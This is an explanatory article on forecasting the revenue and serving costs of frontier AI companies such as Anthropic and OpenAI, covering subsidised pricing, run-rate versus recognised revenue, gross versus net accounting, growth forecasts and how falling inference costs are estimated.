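# Forecasting the revenue of frontier AI companies: serving costs, subsidised prices and later price rises

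## What does a revenue forecast for an AI company have to explain?

A frontier AI company develops and sells the most capable general AI models. The main examples are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google. Google also earns money from search advertising and other businesses, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on what people pay for their models and on money from investors. Anthropic opened its accounts to the public in October 2026 and listed its shares the next month, so outsiders can now work from its filed figures instead of leaks. Forecasting such a company's revenue means estimating how much of the service customers will buy, and at what price. Most people who want the forecast also want to know whether the revenue will cover the costs, which is much harder to answer.

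### What customers buy

AI companies meter their service in tokens, pieces of text a few characters long. A model reads requests and writes answers in tokens, and each one takes some computation. Running a finished model to answer requests is called inference. Training is the computation that produces the model, before anyone can buy it. Both need compute, meaning chips, data centres and power, which the company owns or rents.

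Businesses and software developers mostly buy through an API, which lets their own programs call the model, and pay per token. *Anthropic*, a profile by the private research firm Sacra, lists Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-range model, at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. At those rates, a request of 3,000 tokens with a 1,000-token answer costs 1.6 cents. An agent, a program that calls the model repeatedly while it edits files and runs tests, can use far more tokens. Two hundred calls, each reading 30,000 tokens and writing 1,000, cost $14 before discounts for text the model has already read.

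Individuals more often pay a flat monthly fee for usage up to a limit. Claude Pro costs $20 a month, and the Max plans, which have larger allowances, cost $100 or $200. Large firms often pay a fee per employee plus API rates for usage. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic earned $26.3 billion from usage fees, or 79% of its revenue, and $6.9 billion from subscriptions. According to Sacra, a little over 11,900 customers supplied 74% of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September, and some 40 million smaller ones supplied the rest. OpenAI has a much larger consumer audience, with more than a billion people using ChatGPT each week, and it has begun to sell advertisements shown to users on its free and Go plans.

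A subscription makes the price per token hard to determine. If a Pro subscriber runs five of the $14 agent tasks in a month, limits permitting, they get $70 of usage at list prices for $20. Their effective price (what the customer pays per unit of usage after discounts, limits and allowances) is then about 29% of the list price. Another subscriber on the same plan who asks one short question a month pays many times the list price.

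You can't tell from either subscriber's bill whether Anthropic is losing money on them. Pricing is subsidised when the effective price is below the cost of serving the usage. If each of the heavy user's five tasks costs Anthropic $2 of compute, it makes $10 on that user, and if each costs $6, it loses $10. Outsiders tend to use list prices as a stand-in for cost because they can look them up, but the two are different. A rise in the effective price after a period of subsidy is called price reversion. This can happen without the company announcing a new price. If it halves the heavy user's allowance, the effective price doubles while the fee stays at $20.

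### Four parts of profit

Profit is revenue minus serving cost, development cost and everything else. It helps to write the revenue and the serving cost per token:

profit = (p − c) × Q − D − O

Here p is the effective price per token, c the serving cost per token and Q the number of tokens sold. D is the cost of development, which includes compute for training and experiments and the researchers' pay. O is other costs, such as sales staff, administration and payments to firms that resell the models. The gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, is (p − c) / p. When p is above c, more usage helps to pay for D and O. When p is below c, more usage increases the loss even as revenue grows.

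Companies do not publish accounts in this form. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic had revenue of $16.956 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, so its operating costs were about $17.5 billion. Sacra gives $9.863 billion of that as compute and infrastructure, a line that mixes serving with development, and cautions that no gross margin follows from it. The remaining $7.7 billion or so includes a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches donations. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes Anthropic's other explanation for the loss: it had bought $5.0 billion of compute at short notice, which "costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts. So c depends on how the company buys its compute as well as on how efficiently its models run. (Anthropic's net loss for the quarter was far larger,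 $23.3 billion, but $21.9 billion of that came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments, and a forecaster of the business can leave it out.)

### Why the forecast is contested

Heavy usage is much better evidence of what customers want at today's price than of what they would buy at a higher one. A company that sells 100 units at $1 each, when each costs $1.50 to serve, has $100 of revenue and loses $50. If it doubles its sales at the same price and cost, both revenue and the loss double. If it raises the price to $2 and customers cut their usage by 70%, it makes $15, but revenue drops to $60, and a forecast that extended the old trend would be far too high. If instead the serving cost falls to $0.50, the company makes $50 without raising its price. Since all three outcomes start from the same sales figures, telling which is likely requires an estimate of what each unit will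 cost to serve and of how strongly usage responds to price (the price elasticity of demand).

Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* predicts that cost pressure on business customers will become acute once AI companies answer to public shareholders. In the summer of 2026, however, Anthropic cut prices, which it estimated took about $600 million off its revenue between the second quarter and the third. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so additional usage and shifts between models must have added about $6.0 billion. This strongly suggests that demand was growing faster than prices were falling, but that could happen whether prices were above or below cost. Rolfes, interviewed for Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* before the filing, named gross margin as the main thing to look for, which is the right choice in the terms used here.

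### Run-rate revenue and recognised revenue

Even the starting point of a forecast, how much revenue the company has now, has several defensible answers. Recognised revenue is what a company enters in its accounts for a past period, in the United States under the standard rules known as GAAP. Run-rate revenue is recent revenue, usually one month's, scaled up to a year. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic's revenue could be put at any of these figures:

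| Measure | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Recognised, nine months to 30 September 2026 | $33.2 billion |
| Recognised, twelve months to 30 September 2026 | $35.3 billion |
| Third quarter ($16.956 billion) times four | $67.8 billion |
| Run rate at 31 October 2026 | $81 billion |

The recognised figures come from the registration statement that Anthropic filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares, which includes unaudited nine-month accounts. The run rate comes from an amendment of 10 November. According to Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds 12 times one month's subscription fees. Outsiders had known of this formula since May, but only from an unnamed source cited by Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews in a passage that Willison (2026) reposted.

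If the 79 to 21 split between usage and subscriptions still held in October, the $81 billion run rate came from about $4.9 billion of usage fees in four weeks and $1.4 billion of subscriptions in a month. Every extra $100 million of usage in those four weeks adds $1.3 billion to the run rate, so an unusually busy or quiet month can change it a lot. Anthropic cautions that holidays can move the figure and that it may include fees from customers the company later finds breaking its rules. Sacra reports Anthropic's estimate that such customers supplied 5–7% of revenue over the nine months, which would be $4 billion to $6 billion of an $81 billion run rate.

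The numbers in the table are consistent. Sacra puts the run rate at $65 billion in July, and Ehsan calculates about $71 billion for the end of September. The midpoint is $68 billion, almost exactly the $67.8 billion obtained by multiplying third-quarter revenue by four. The run rate then rose about 14% in October. Growth therefore explains most of the gap between $67.8 billion and $81 billion, without any accounting trick. Revenue for calendar 2026 will still be well below the $81 billion headline figure. If sales stayed at October's pace for the whole fourth quarter, it would be about $53.5 billion.

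None of these measures shows how much customers have committed to spend. Anthropic's contracted revenue not yet recognised was $13.8 billion at the end of September, about a sixth of the October run rate. Its own spending commitments are much firmer. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) gives $70.7 billion of purchase commitments and leases due within twelve months of 30 September, nearly all for compute, and some of the contracts require payment even for unused capacity. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, makes this mismatch the main point about the filing, since Anthropic would still owe these commitments if its customers left.

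The growth a forecast implies depends on the base. A forecast of $120 billion for 2027, for example, would be 240% above revenue in the twelve months to September, 77% above the annualised third quarter, and 48% above the October run rate. The forecast itself depends heavily on the growth rate assumed. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculated next year's revenue from the filing and got about $82 billion by carrying the third quarter's slowdown forward, and about $193 billion by using the slowest of eight growth rates measured from the company's history. Both figures predate the October run rate. The lower one now looks very cautious, since it is about what Anthropic would take in if sales stopped growing after October.

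### Gross and net sales through partners

Companies also differ in how they record sales made through partners. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude to their cloud customers, and *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) points out that more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through such sales. Anthropic uses gross accounting, so if a customer pays $100 through a cloud provider, it records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI uses net accounting for certain partner sales and records only its own share. Both methods comply with GAAP. Which method applies depends on the company's role in the sale, particularly who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product.

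This difference produced two figures for OpenAI's revenue, $20 billion apart, in the autumn of 2026. On 29 September *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was close to $70 billion, up more than 70% since the start of the third quarter. Nine days later *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put it at $50 billion. The $70 billion was OpenAI's revenue "grossed up" to Anthropic's method, because investors wanted to compare the two companies, and OpenAI had not lost any business between the reports. If partner sales account for the whole gap, partners were keeping $20 billion a year. Customers would then be buying $40 billion a year through them if OpenAI's share of those sales is a half, or $25 billion if it is a fifth.

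Recognised revenue offers a check on whether a run rate of $50 billion or $70 billion matches the accounts. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* cites a person familiar with what the company told investors. If the run rate grew 70% over the quarter to $50 billion, it started at about $29 billion and averaged close to $40 billion, which gives about $10 billion in revenue for the quarter, in line with the report. The same calculation with $70 billion gives almost $14 billion. This is a rough estimate that assumes straight-line growth within the quarter, but the gap is too wide for that to matter.

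A forecaster who misses the change of method can go wrong in either direction. Comparing the net $29 billion of early July with the gross $70 billion of late September gives growth of about 140% in three months, twice the real rate. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI ended November at $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below what it had hoped for. Comparing that net figure with September's gross $70 billion would wrongly show a 29% fall.

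Whether revenue is counted gross or net also changes comparisons between companies. Anthropic's $81 billion is 1.6 times OpenAI's $50 billion but only about 1.2 times OpenAI's grossed-up $70 billion. Outsiders can't precisely convert Anthropic's figure to net, because Anthropic does not disclose what it pays each cloud partner. If 40% of its October run rate came through partners who kept a fifth, the net figure would be about $74.5 billion. If they kept half, it would be about $65 billion.

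Margins are easier to get wrong than growth, because the place where a company enters the partner's cut matters too. Take a $100 sale on which the partner keeps $20 and serving costs $40 (both numbers invented for illustration):

| Treatment of the partner's $20 | Revenue | Direct cost | Gross margin | Left over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gross, cut entered under sales and marketing | $100 | $40 | 60% | $40 |
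| Gross, cut entered as a direct cost | $100 | $60 | 40% | $40 |
| Net | $80 | $40 | 50% | $40 |

The company keeps $40 in every case, but its gross margin ranges from 40% to 60%. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) argues that Anthropic's accounting for these sales inflates its headline revenue relative to companies that report net. Compared with net accounting, gross accounting raises the gross margin if the partner's cut is counted under sales and marketing, and lowers it if the cut is counted as a direct cost. An analyst who applied the 60% from the top row to a rival's net revenue of $80 would expect $48 of gross profit from a sale that yields $40.

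## How fast has revenue grown, and how well have forecasts done?

OpenAI took in about $28 million in 2022, the year it released ChatGPT. By the autumn of 2026 its run rate was $50 billion, and Anthropic's had gone from $87 million to $81 billion in under three years. The table below uses run rates because neither company published accounts for most of that time. Anthropic's figures come mostly from its own announcements, which Willison and Futurum Group collected. The August 2025 figures come from *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry. The last column adds OpenAI's partly net figures to Anthropic's gross ones.

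| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2024 | $2 billion | $0.09 billion | $2.1 billion |
| January 2025 | about $5.5 billion | $1 billion | $6.5 billion |
| August 2025 | $13 billion | $5 billion | $18 billion |
| January 2026 | about $21 billion | $9 billion | $30 billion |
| End of March 2026 | about $25 billion | $30 billion | $55 billion |
| August 2026 | $40 billion | $65 billion | $105 billion |
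| End of September 2026 | $50 billion | $71 billion | $121 billion |
| End of October 2026 | $50 billion | $81 billion | $131 billion |

The OpenAI entries marked "about" are Epoch's combined totals minus Anthropic's run rate. The October entry assumes no change between late September and the end of November. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, also gives roughly $50 billion for the end of November.

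Epoch researchers You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, calculated that the combined run rate grew 3.1 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025. By August 2026 it had grown another 3.5 times, a pace of 7.5 times a year. They noted that growth might be slowing within 2026, since the total nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again. The autumn figures are consistent with a slowdown. The run rate rose from $105 billion to $131 billion in about three months, a pace of roughly 2.5 times a year, or a third of the pace in August.

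### Anthropic's slowdown and OpenAI's plateau

Anthropic's quarterly revenue is a cleaner measure of growth than its run rates. Most of these figures come from Sacra, which takes them from the company's filing, and the figure for the second quarter of 2025 comes from investor documents reported by Fortune (2026). The figures for the first and last quarters of 2025 were calculated by subtracting the other known figures from totals for longer periods.

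| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q1 2025 | $0.38 billion | |
| Q2 2025 | $0.79 billion | 109% |
| Q3 2025 | $1.38 billion | 76% |
| Q4 2025 | $2.04 billion | 48% |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | 132% |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% |

Anthropic's updated filing showed quarterly revenue growth falling from 144% to 47% in the third quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The larger base doesn't fully explain the slowdown, because the dollars added also fell, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. Price cuts explain little of it. They reduced revenue by $600 million, and without them growth would have been about 52%. Annual comparisons hide the slowdown almost completely. First-half revenue was about 13.5 times that of a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3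 billion in revenue*), and third-quarter revenue was still 12.3 times the year-earlier figure.

Growth had also fallen to 48% at the end of 2025, and the next two quarters were the fastest in the table, so one slow quarter is weak evidence of a lasting slowdown. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributed the weak third quarter to a temporary decline in model quality relative to rivals. Users disliked several versions of Anthropic's Opus model, its stronger Fable model had data retention problems, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Mowshowitz also mentioned claims that usage dips in the summer, and expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. Anthropic's run rate rose 14% in October, after growing about 4.5% a month in August and September, which supports that expectation so far. But this is only one month of data, and Ehsan notes that Anthropic itself warns that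 run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply.

OpenAI's run rate, by contrast, stopped growing after the third quarter, when its revenue had risen nearly 50% following a period of slower growth, according to The Information. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Forlini, this was at least partly due to the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model. Forlini adds that a new Google model has been taking market share, and Landymore that existing customers had not increased their spending. In August and September OpenAI added about $10 billion to its run rate and Anthropic about $6 billion. In October Anthropic added $10 billion and OpenAI apparently nothing. Some of these changes probably came from business shifting between the two companies, which makes their combined total easier to forecast than either company's alone. The next few calculations use the combined total.

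### Three forecasts from one starting point

Suppose a forecaster knows only this growth history and wants to predict the combined run rate in autumn 2028, two years after it was $131 billion in October 2026.

One approach is to extend the trend, so that if revenue multiplies by g each year, it will be $131 billion × g² after two years. The difficulty is choosing the period from which to measure g. Combined revenue grew 4.7 times in 2025, which gives a forecast of $2.9 trillion, while the recent pace of 2.5 times a year gives $820 billion. Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) handled this by fitting two models to OpenAI's history, one with a constant growth rate and one that allowed the rate to change at some point, and comparing them with a standard statistical criterion. This is a sensible check for past changes, but it can't detect a change that has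 only just begun. Growth also has to slow fairly soon, since, as You and Bye point out, revenue that triples every year would match the whole world economy in about six years.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* (2025) looked for precedents among US companies. It found four in the past fifty years that grew from under $1 billion of revenue to over $10 billion within three years, excluding growth that came mainly from mergers: Google, Uber, the vaccine maker Moderna and the gas exporter Cheniere Energy. Only Google went on to reach $100 billion. It also found seven companies that grew from about $10 billion to $100 billion in ten years or less. Tesla and Meta were the fastest, at seven years, and the group's median growth rate was 1.3 times a year. Outside the United States, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, did it in five years. Doubling revenue in a single year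 from above $10 billion was rarer. Nvidia did it twice, while Gilead Sciences and Cheniere each did it once, then stagnated and shrank.

If their revenue multiplied by 1.3 each year, the two AI companies would reach about $220 billion. At Nvidia's best pace, a little over 2 times a year, they would reach about $520 billion. The lower figure is less pessimistic than it looks, because 1.3 is the median for seven companies chosen for having reached $100 billion, so it leaves out every company that reached $10 billion and stalled.

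The third approach treats revenue as an adoption curve, which rises quickly while most potential customers have yet to buy and flattens as they run out. The usual formula is the logistic curve:

R(t) = K / (1 + ((K − R₀) / R₀) × e^(−rt))

Here R₀ is today's run rate, K the ceiling, t the time in years, and r the growth rate when revenue is far below the ceiling. K is the hardest of these to estimate. Epoch's 2025 analysis of OpenAI offers one estimate. If AI made all work that can be done remotely 10% more productive, and that work is a fifth of a $110 trillion world economy, the gain would be $2.2 trillion a year, and a seller who captured a tenth of it would earn $220 billion. Epoch meant this as a rough figure for OpenAI's current and near-term products, so it is a low ceiling for two companies with better products. A ceiling of $1 trillion is closer to what You and Bye consider possible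 for the whole industry. For each ceiling, r can be set so that the curve starts at today's $131 billion and is growing at 2.5 times a year.

| Method | Assumption | Run rate in autumn 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trend | 2025 pace, 4.7 times a year | $2.9 trillion |
| Trend | 2024 pace, 3.1 times a year | $1.26 trillion |
| Trend | Recent pace, 2.5 times a year | $820 billion |
| Base rate | Nvidia's best two years, about 2 times a year | $520 billion |
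| Base rate | Median company that reached $100 billion, 1.3 times a year | $220 billion |
| Adoption curve | Ceiling of $1 trillion | $550 billion |
| Adoption curve | Ceiling of $220 billion | $218 billion |

The highest result is thirteen times the lowest. Even without the 2024 and 2025 trends, which have probably been out of date since the autumn, the results range almost fourfold, from $218 billion to $820 billion. Two of the low results agree only by coincidence, and they imply very different growth rates in 2028. At 1.3 times a year, revenue would still be growing 30% a year, but on the curve with the $220 billion ceiling, growth would have slowed to about 6%. That difference matters a lot to a company with years of compute contracts to pay for.

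Both adoption curves match today's revenue and growth, so the sales figures can't distinguish them. Fitting a curve to early adoption can be badly misleading. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, tracked paid seats on ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large firms. Seats went from 150,000 in January 2024 to 600,000 in April and 1.2 million in June, then took eight months to reach 2 million. Monthly growth had fallen from about 59% to under 7%, which looked like saturation, but OpenAI's total revenue run rate more than doubled over the next six months or so. The seat count covered only one product and didn't measure how much customers used it.

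### Better models or wider adoption

You and Bye separate two sources of growth. Progress means models can do more, which makes them worth paying for in new uses. Diffusion means more people and firms start using what the models can already do. In the formula above, diffusion moves revenue towards K, and progress raises K.

In a hypothetical firm of 1,000 programmers, 200 each use $100 of AI a month, for a total of $20,000. If the number of users rises to 800, the firm spends $80,000 a month without any improvement in the model. If a better model then takes on larger jobs and usage rises to $300 each, the total reaches $240,000. If models had stopped improving when only 200 programmers used them, the firm's spending could still have quadrupled, but it would then have levelled off.

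You and Bye think that if AI progress stopped now, revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while through diffusion, though they expect diffusion to slow significantly after a few years. How long the growth lasts depends on how much of the existing market is already buying. With a ceiling of $220 billion, nearly all the growth would be over within a year or so. With a ceiling of $1 trillion, the combined run rate would reach about $780 billion in three years and still be rising. You and Bye add that if models keep improving and combined revenue passes $300 billion a year by August 2027, AI will eventually be a trillion-dollar industry even if capabilities freeze at that point. Growth of 2.5 times a year from October would give about $270 billion by then, just short of that threshold.

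The history suggests that new capabilities and gradual adoption together drive revenue. You and Bye describe a jump after ChatGPT's launch, when OpenAI's revenue went from tens of millions of dollars to $1 billion annualised, then slower growth in 2024, when it tripled. They see a possible second jump around the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in late 2025, when coding agents became good enough. If each capability threshold starts its own adoption curve, total revenue is the sum of those curves, and a forecast depends on how many thresholds are left. Obvious candidates for the next ones are automating large projects or office work outside programming.

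Customer counts are consistent with growth through diffusion, but they don't rule out better capabilities as the cause. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, the number of Anthropic customers paying $100,000 or more rose 12.5-fold, from 950 to 11,900, while revenue rose 12.3-fold. On these numbers, almost all the growth came from having more large customers rather than from each one spending more. But a customer also enters the group by raising its spending from $50,000 to $100,000, and many of the new ones may have come only because coding agents had improved. I would expect a freeze in capabilities to affect the companies' total revenue slowly, while a weak release can hurt a single company within a couple of months, as OpenAI's experience in the autumn suggests.

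### How past forecasts turned out

The companies' own projections have mostly been too low. In the third quarter of 2025 OpenAI expected revenue of $13 billion that year, growing 2.3 times in 2026, 2 times in 2027 and 1.6 times in 2028, when it would reach about $100 billion. If revenue in the fourth quarter of 2026 matches the current $50 billion run rate, the year's total will be about $34 billion, roughly 15% more than the $30 billion that projection implied. But OpenAI has since raised its targets. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, hinted at $100 billion by 2027, a year earlier than projected (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s revenue is ‘well more’ than reports*). In November 2026 revenue was 20% below OpenAI's internal target, which implies a target run rate of around $62 billion.

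Anthropic underestimated its revenue by much more. In late 2025 it projected $70 billion, apparently for 2028, according to AIgazine, a minor news site. Its run rate passed that in September 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a developer conference that the company had planned for growth of 10 times a year and had seen 80 times in the first quarter of 2026, according to the newsletter Analytics Drift. The figure of 80 is roughly a tripling in one quarter, compounded over four (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81). That pace was unlikely to last, and the plan of 10 times now looks close. The run rate grew 9 times in the ten months to October, and 2026 revenue is on course to be nearly 12 times that of 2025.

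Amodei was also right about Anthropic overtaking OpenAI. In a December 2025 interview reprinted by Fortune (2026), he called it perhaps the most likely outcome that Anthropic's revenue would pass OpenAI's within a year. It did so around the end of March on the companies' own figures, or about May if OpenAI's sales are adjusted to Anthropic's gross method. Anthropic's lead had nearly vanished by the end of September, when OpenAI was close to $70 billion and Anthropic was at $71 billion on the adjusted figures that Mills reported.

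Epoch's extrapolations were accurate for OpenAI until autumn 2026 but too low for Anthropic. In October 2025 Epoch expected OpenAI to pass $20 billion by the end of that year, and OpenAI had about $21 billion. Extending the same growth of 3.2 times a year gives about $42 billion for August 2026, close to the actual figure of just over $40 billion. gu-log's *Epoch Data* (2026), a blog summary, reports that in February 2026 Epoch extrapolated both companies' revenue and had Anthropic overtaking OpenAI around August at about $43 billion, with a 90% interval from February 2026 to April 2027. Anthropic overtook OpenAI four or five months earlier than that, still within the interval, and by August it was at $65 billion, about 50% above the forecast. Anthropic had already been growing 10 times a year, but that growth gave no indication of how fast coding agents would spread. OpenAI fell below its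 trend in the autumn, and had $50 billion at the end of November when the trend would have given about $60 billion.

Published forecasts of an outright stall, with a date and a number, are hard to find. The nearest is Epoch's base-rate analysis of October 2025, in which Epoch judged that OpenAI would probably not reach $100 billion in 2028 because no company had grown that fast from that size. Epoch described $50 billion in 2028 as an impressive result that would still fall short of $100 billion. OpenAI's run rate reached $50 billion in September 2026, two years early. Anthropic's growth was even further outside the historical record. Its run rate rose from $9 billion to $81 billion in ten months, whereas the fastest US company on Epoch's list took seven years to grow from $10 billion to $100 billion. The base rates came from firms that had to build factories, open shops or win over advertisers,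 and none of them sold a product that improved as much every few months as AI models do.

The question Epoch asked is still open. To take in $100 billion in 2028, OpenAI would now have to start growing again, with revenue rising about 1.7-fold a year in 2027 and 2028. That is faster than the median of 1.3 but slower than Nvidia's two best years, so it would no longer be unprecedented.

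## What does it cost to answer a request, and how is that cost changing?

Most of the cost of answering a request is for chips, so an outsider can estimate it without seeing a company's accounts. The estimate requires four numbers: the rent on a chip, the chip's theoretical speed, the number of arithmetic operations the model performs per token, and utilisation, which is the share of that speed the company uses.

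cost per million tokens = 10⁶ × (rent per hour ÷ 3,600) × operations per token ÷ (chip speed × utilisation)

Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training. Many large models use only some of them for any one token (a mixture-of-experts design), and only these active parameters add to the arithmetic. Each needs about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so a model with 1 trillion active parameters needs about 2 × 10¹² operations per token. Suppose a chip does 10¹⁶ operations a second, about right for Nvidia's Blackwell generation in low-precision arithmetic, and rents for $4.30 an hour. At 60% utilisation it does 6 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, enough for 3,000 tokens a second or 10.8 million an hour, so a million tokens cost about $0.40.

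The cost of $0.40 per million tokens depends on each of these numbers. At 30% utilisation it would be $0.80, and for a model with 50 billion active parameters it would be $0.02. Claude Sonnet 5.5's list price for reading is $2 per million tokens, but you can't work out Anthropic's margin by comparing that with $0.40, because Anthropic does not publish the model's size.

### Why writing costs more than reading

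The $0.40 applies to input tokens, which the model reads. It can process thousands of them at once, so the chips' arithmetic speed limits how fast it runs. It has to write output tokens one at a time, because each depends on the one before. For each one, the chips must fetch the active parameters from memory, along with stored data about the conversation so far (the key-value cache). With a single user, the chips spend almost all their time waiting for memory.

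Companies get around this by answering many users together in a batch, so that one fetch of the parameters serves everyone. They can't share the notes, since each conversation has its own. Suppose the parameters take up 0.5 terabytes, the notes take 10 kilobytes per token of conversation, and each chip reads 8 terabytes a second from memory, which is roughly what a Blackwell chip can do. The model is too big for one chip, but spreading it over a rack gives the same cost per token, because the rack's memory speed and arithmetic speed grow together. With the chip and rent from before, a million output tokens cost:

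| Users in the batch | Conversations of 100,000 tokens | Conversations of 1 million tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $75 | $76 |
| 100 | $0.90 | $2.24 |
| 300 | $0.40 | $1.74 |

At 300 users with the shorter conversations, arithmetic takes as long as memory access, so writing costs the same as reading and a bigger batch would save nothing. With million-token conversations, the notes alone keep the cost several times higher. Real costs are higher than those in the table because memory rarely runs at full speed, notes take up space that a bigger batch would need, and users don't like to wait. If batches are two to five times too small and other waste in writing triples the cost, output costs 6 to 15 times as much as input.

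The price gap between input and output is smaller. *AI inference pricing is more volatile than most people realize*, a post from the makers of a weekly index of 1,752 price listings at 44 vendors, reports that output costs 3.74 times as much as input on average. The ratio for Sonnet 5.5 is five.

### What caching and patient customers save

An agent rereads most of the same conversation at every step. If the company caches its computation on that text, it pays only to store and fetch the results instead of repeating the work. The 200-call agent task from earlier cost $14 at list prices. If 27,000 of the 30,000 tokens it reads in each call repeat earlier text, a caching discount of 66%, the average in the same index, cuts the cost to $6.87. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, put cached tokens at around a tenth of the normal price, and at that price the task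 would cost $4.28. Only about one in five listings in the index offers caching.

Customers who can wait also save the company money, because their jobs can run overnight. A rented chip costs as much at night as during the working day, and utilisation in the formula covers idle hours as well as inefficient ones. If overnight jobs raise average utilisation from 40% to 60%, the cost of a million input tokens falls from $0.60 to $0.40, and the company can pass on some of the saving as a discount.

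### Chips, models and software

Three kinds of improvement lower the cost, and each changes a different part of the formula. In this hypothetical example, they arrive one after another. The example starts with an H100, an Nvidia chip from the generation before Blackwell, which costs $2.50 an hour and performs 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.

| Step | Cost per million input tokens |
| --- | --- |
| Model with 1 trillion active parameters on an H100 | $1.16 |
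| Same model on a Blackwell chip at $4.30 an hour | $0.40 |
| Equally capable model with 250 billion active parameters | $0.10 |
| Better serving software, raising utilisation from 60% to 80% | $0.075 |

The total gain is about 15-fold, which comes from multiplying a factor of 2.9 from the chip, 4 from the smaller model and 1.3 from the software. In practice these sources overlap. Part of the Blackwell chip's advantage comes from storing numbers in four bits instead of eight, which helps only if engineers can make the model work at that precision. Developers get the same capability from fewer active parameters by using better training data, distillation (training a small model on a larger one's answers) and sparser mixture-of-experts designs. Serving software can also make batches bigger and compress the notes the model keeps on the text so far, which matters most for output.

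A newer model may also need fewer tokens for the same result. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a blog post about Epoch AI's data, compares two OpenAI models on a set of university-level maths problems. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to get about 27% of them right. In December, GPT-5.2 on its low reasoning setting got the same score with 5 million. GPT-5.2 used about a ninth as many tokens, but if each token cost three times as much, the total cost would be a little over a third of o4-mini's.

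### How fast the price of a given capability has fallen

Outsiders can't observe serving costs directly, so researchers track the fixed-capability price, the lowest price at which a customer can buy a given level of performance. They define the level by a score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions.

Epoch AI measured how fast the price of a given level of performance fell on six benchmarks, using data from April 2023 to March 2025. For each score, it found the lowest price per token among models that could match that score. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across all the scores, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The fastest falls came in the last year of data, and Epoch AI was unsure they would persist.

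Gundlach and colleagues thought that price per token was the wrong thing to measure, because recent models use many more tokens to answer the same question. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by its price at the cheapest provider, which gave the cost of the whole test. Their prices run from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted this equation:

log(cost of the test) = a + b × score + d × time

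Here d is the yearly change in cost at a fixed score. The score is transformed so that going from 80% to 90% counts for as much as going from 64% to 80%. The main estimates use only models that no earlier model beat on both price and score. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the cost fell 5.3-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.4 to 11.5. On competition maths problems it fell 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9). On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on real software faults, the estimate was a 4.7-fold fall. That estimate rests on only 13 data points, and its interval of 0.7 to 32 is too wide to rule out a price rise.

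Costs also fell much faster for the best models, by 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA-Diamond scores compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest. A single rate for "AI prices" averages over these very different markets, so a forecaster needs the rate for the level of capability that customers will buy.

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that token prices fell about 600-fold from 2020 to 2026, or roughly 2.9-fold a year. Prices of economy models halved every 1.10 years and those of mid-range models every 1.55 years. These rates are slower partly because an economy model of 2026 is far better than one of 2023, and a price series for the whole tier does not adjust for that improvement.

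The table applies each yearly rate to a task that costs $10 today. Some of these rates may not last two years.

| Source | What stays fixed | Fall per year | Cost of the $10 task after two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | GPT-4's score on science questions, price per token | 40-fold | $0.006 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | GPQA-Diamond score, cost of the whole test | 5.3-fold (2.4 to 11.5) | $0.35 ($0.08 to $1.67) |
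| Du | Economy tier, price per token | 1.9-fold | $2.84 |

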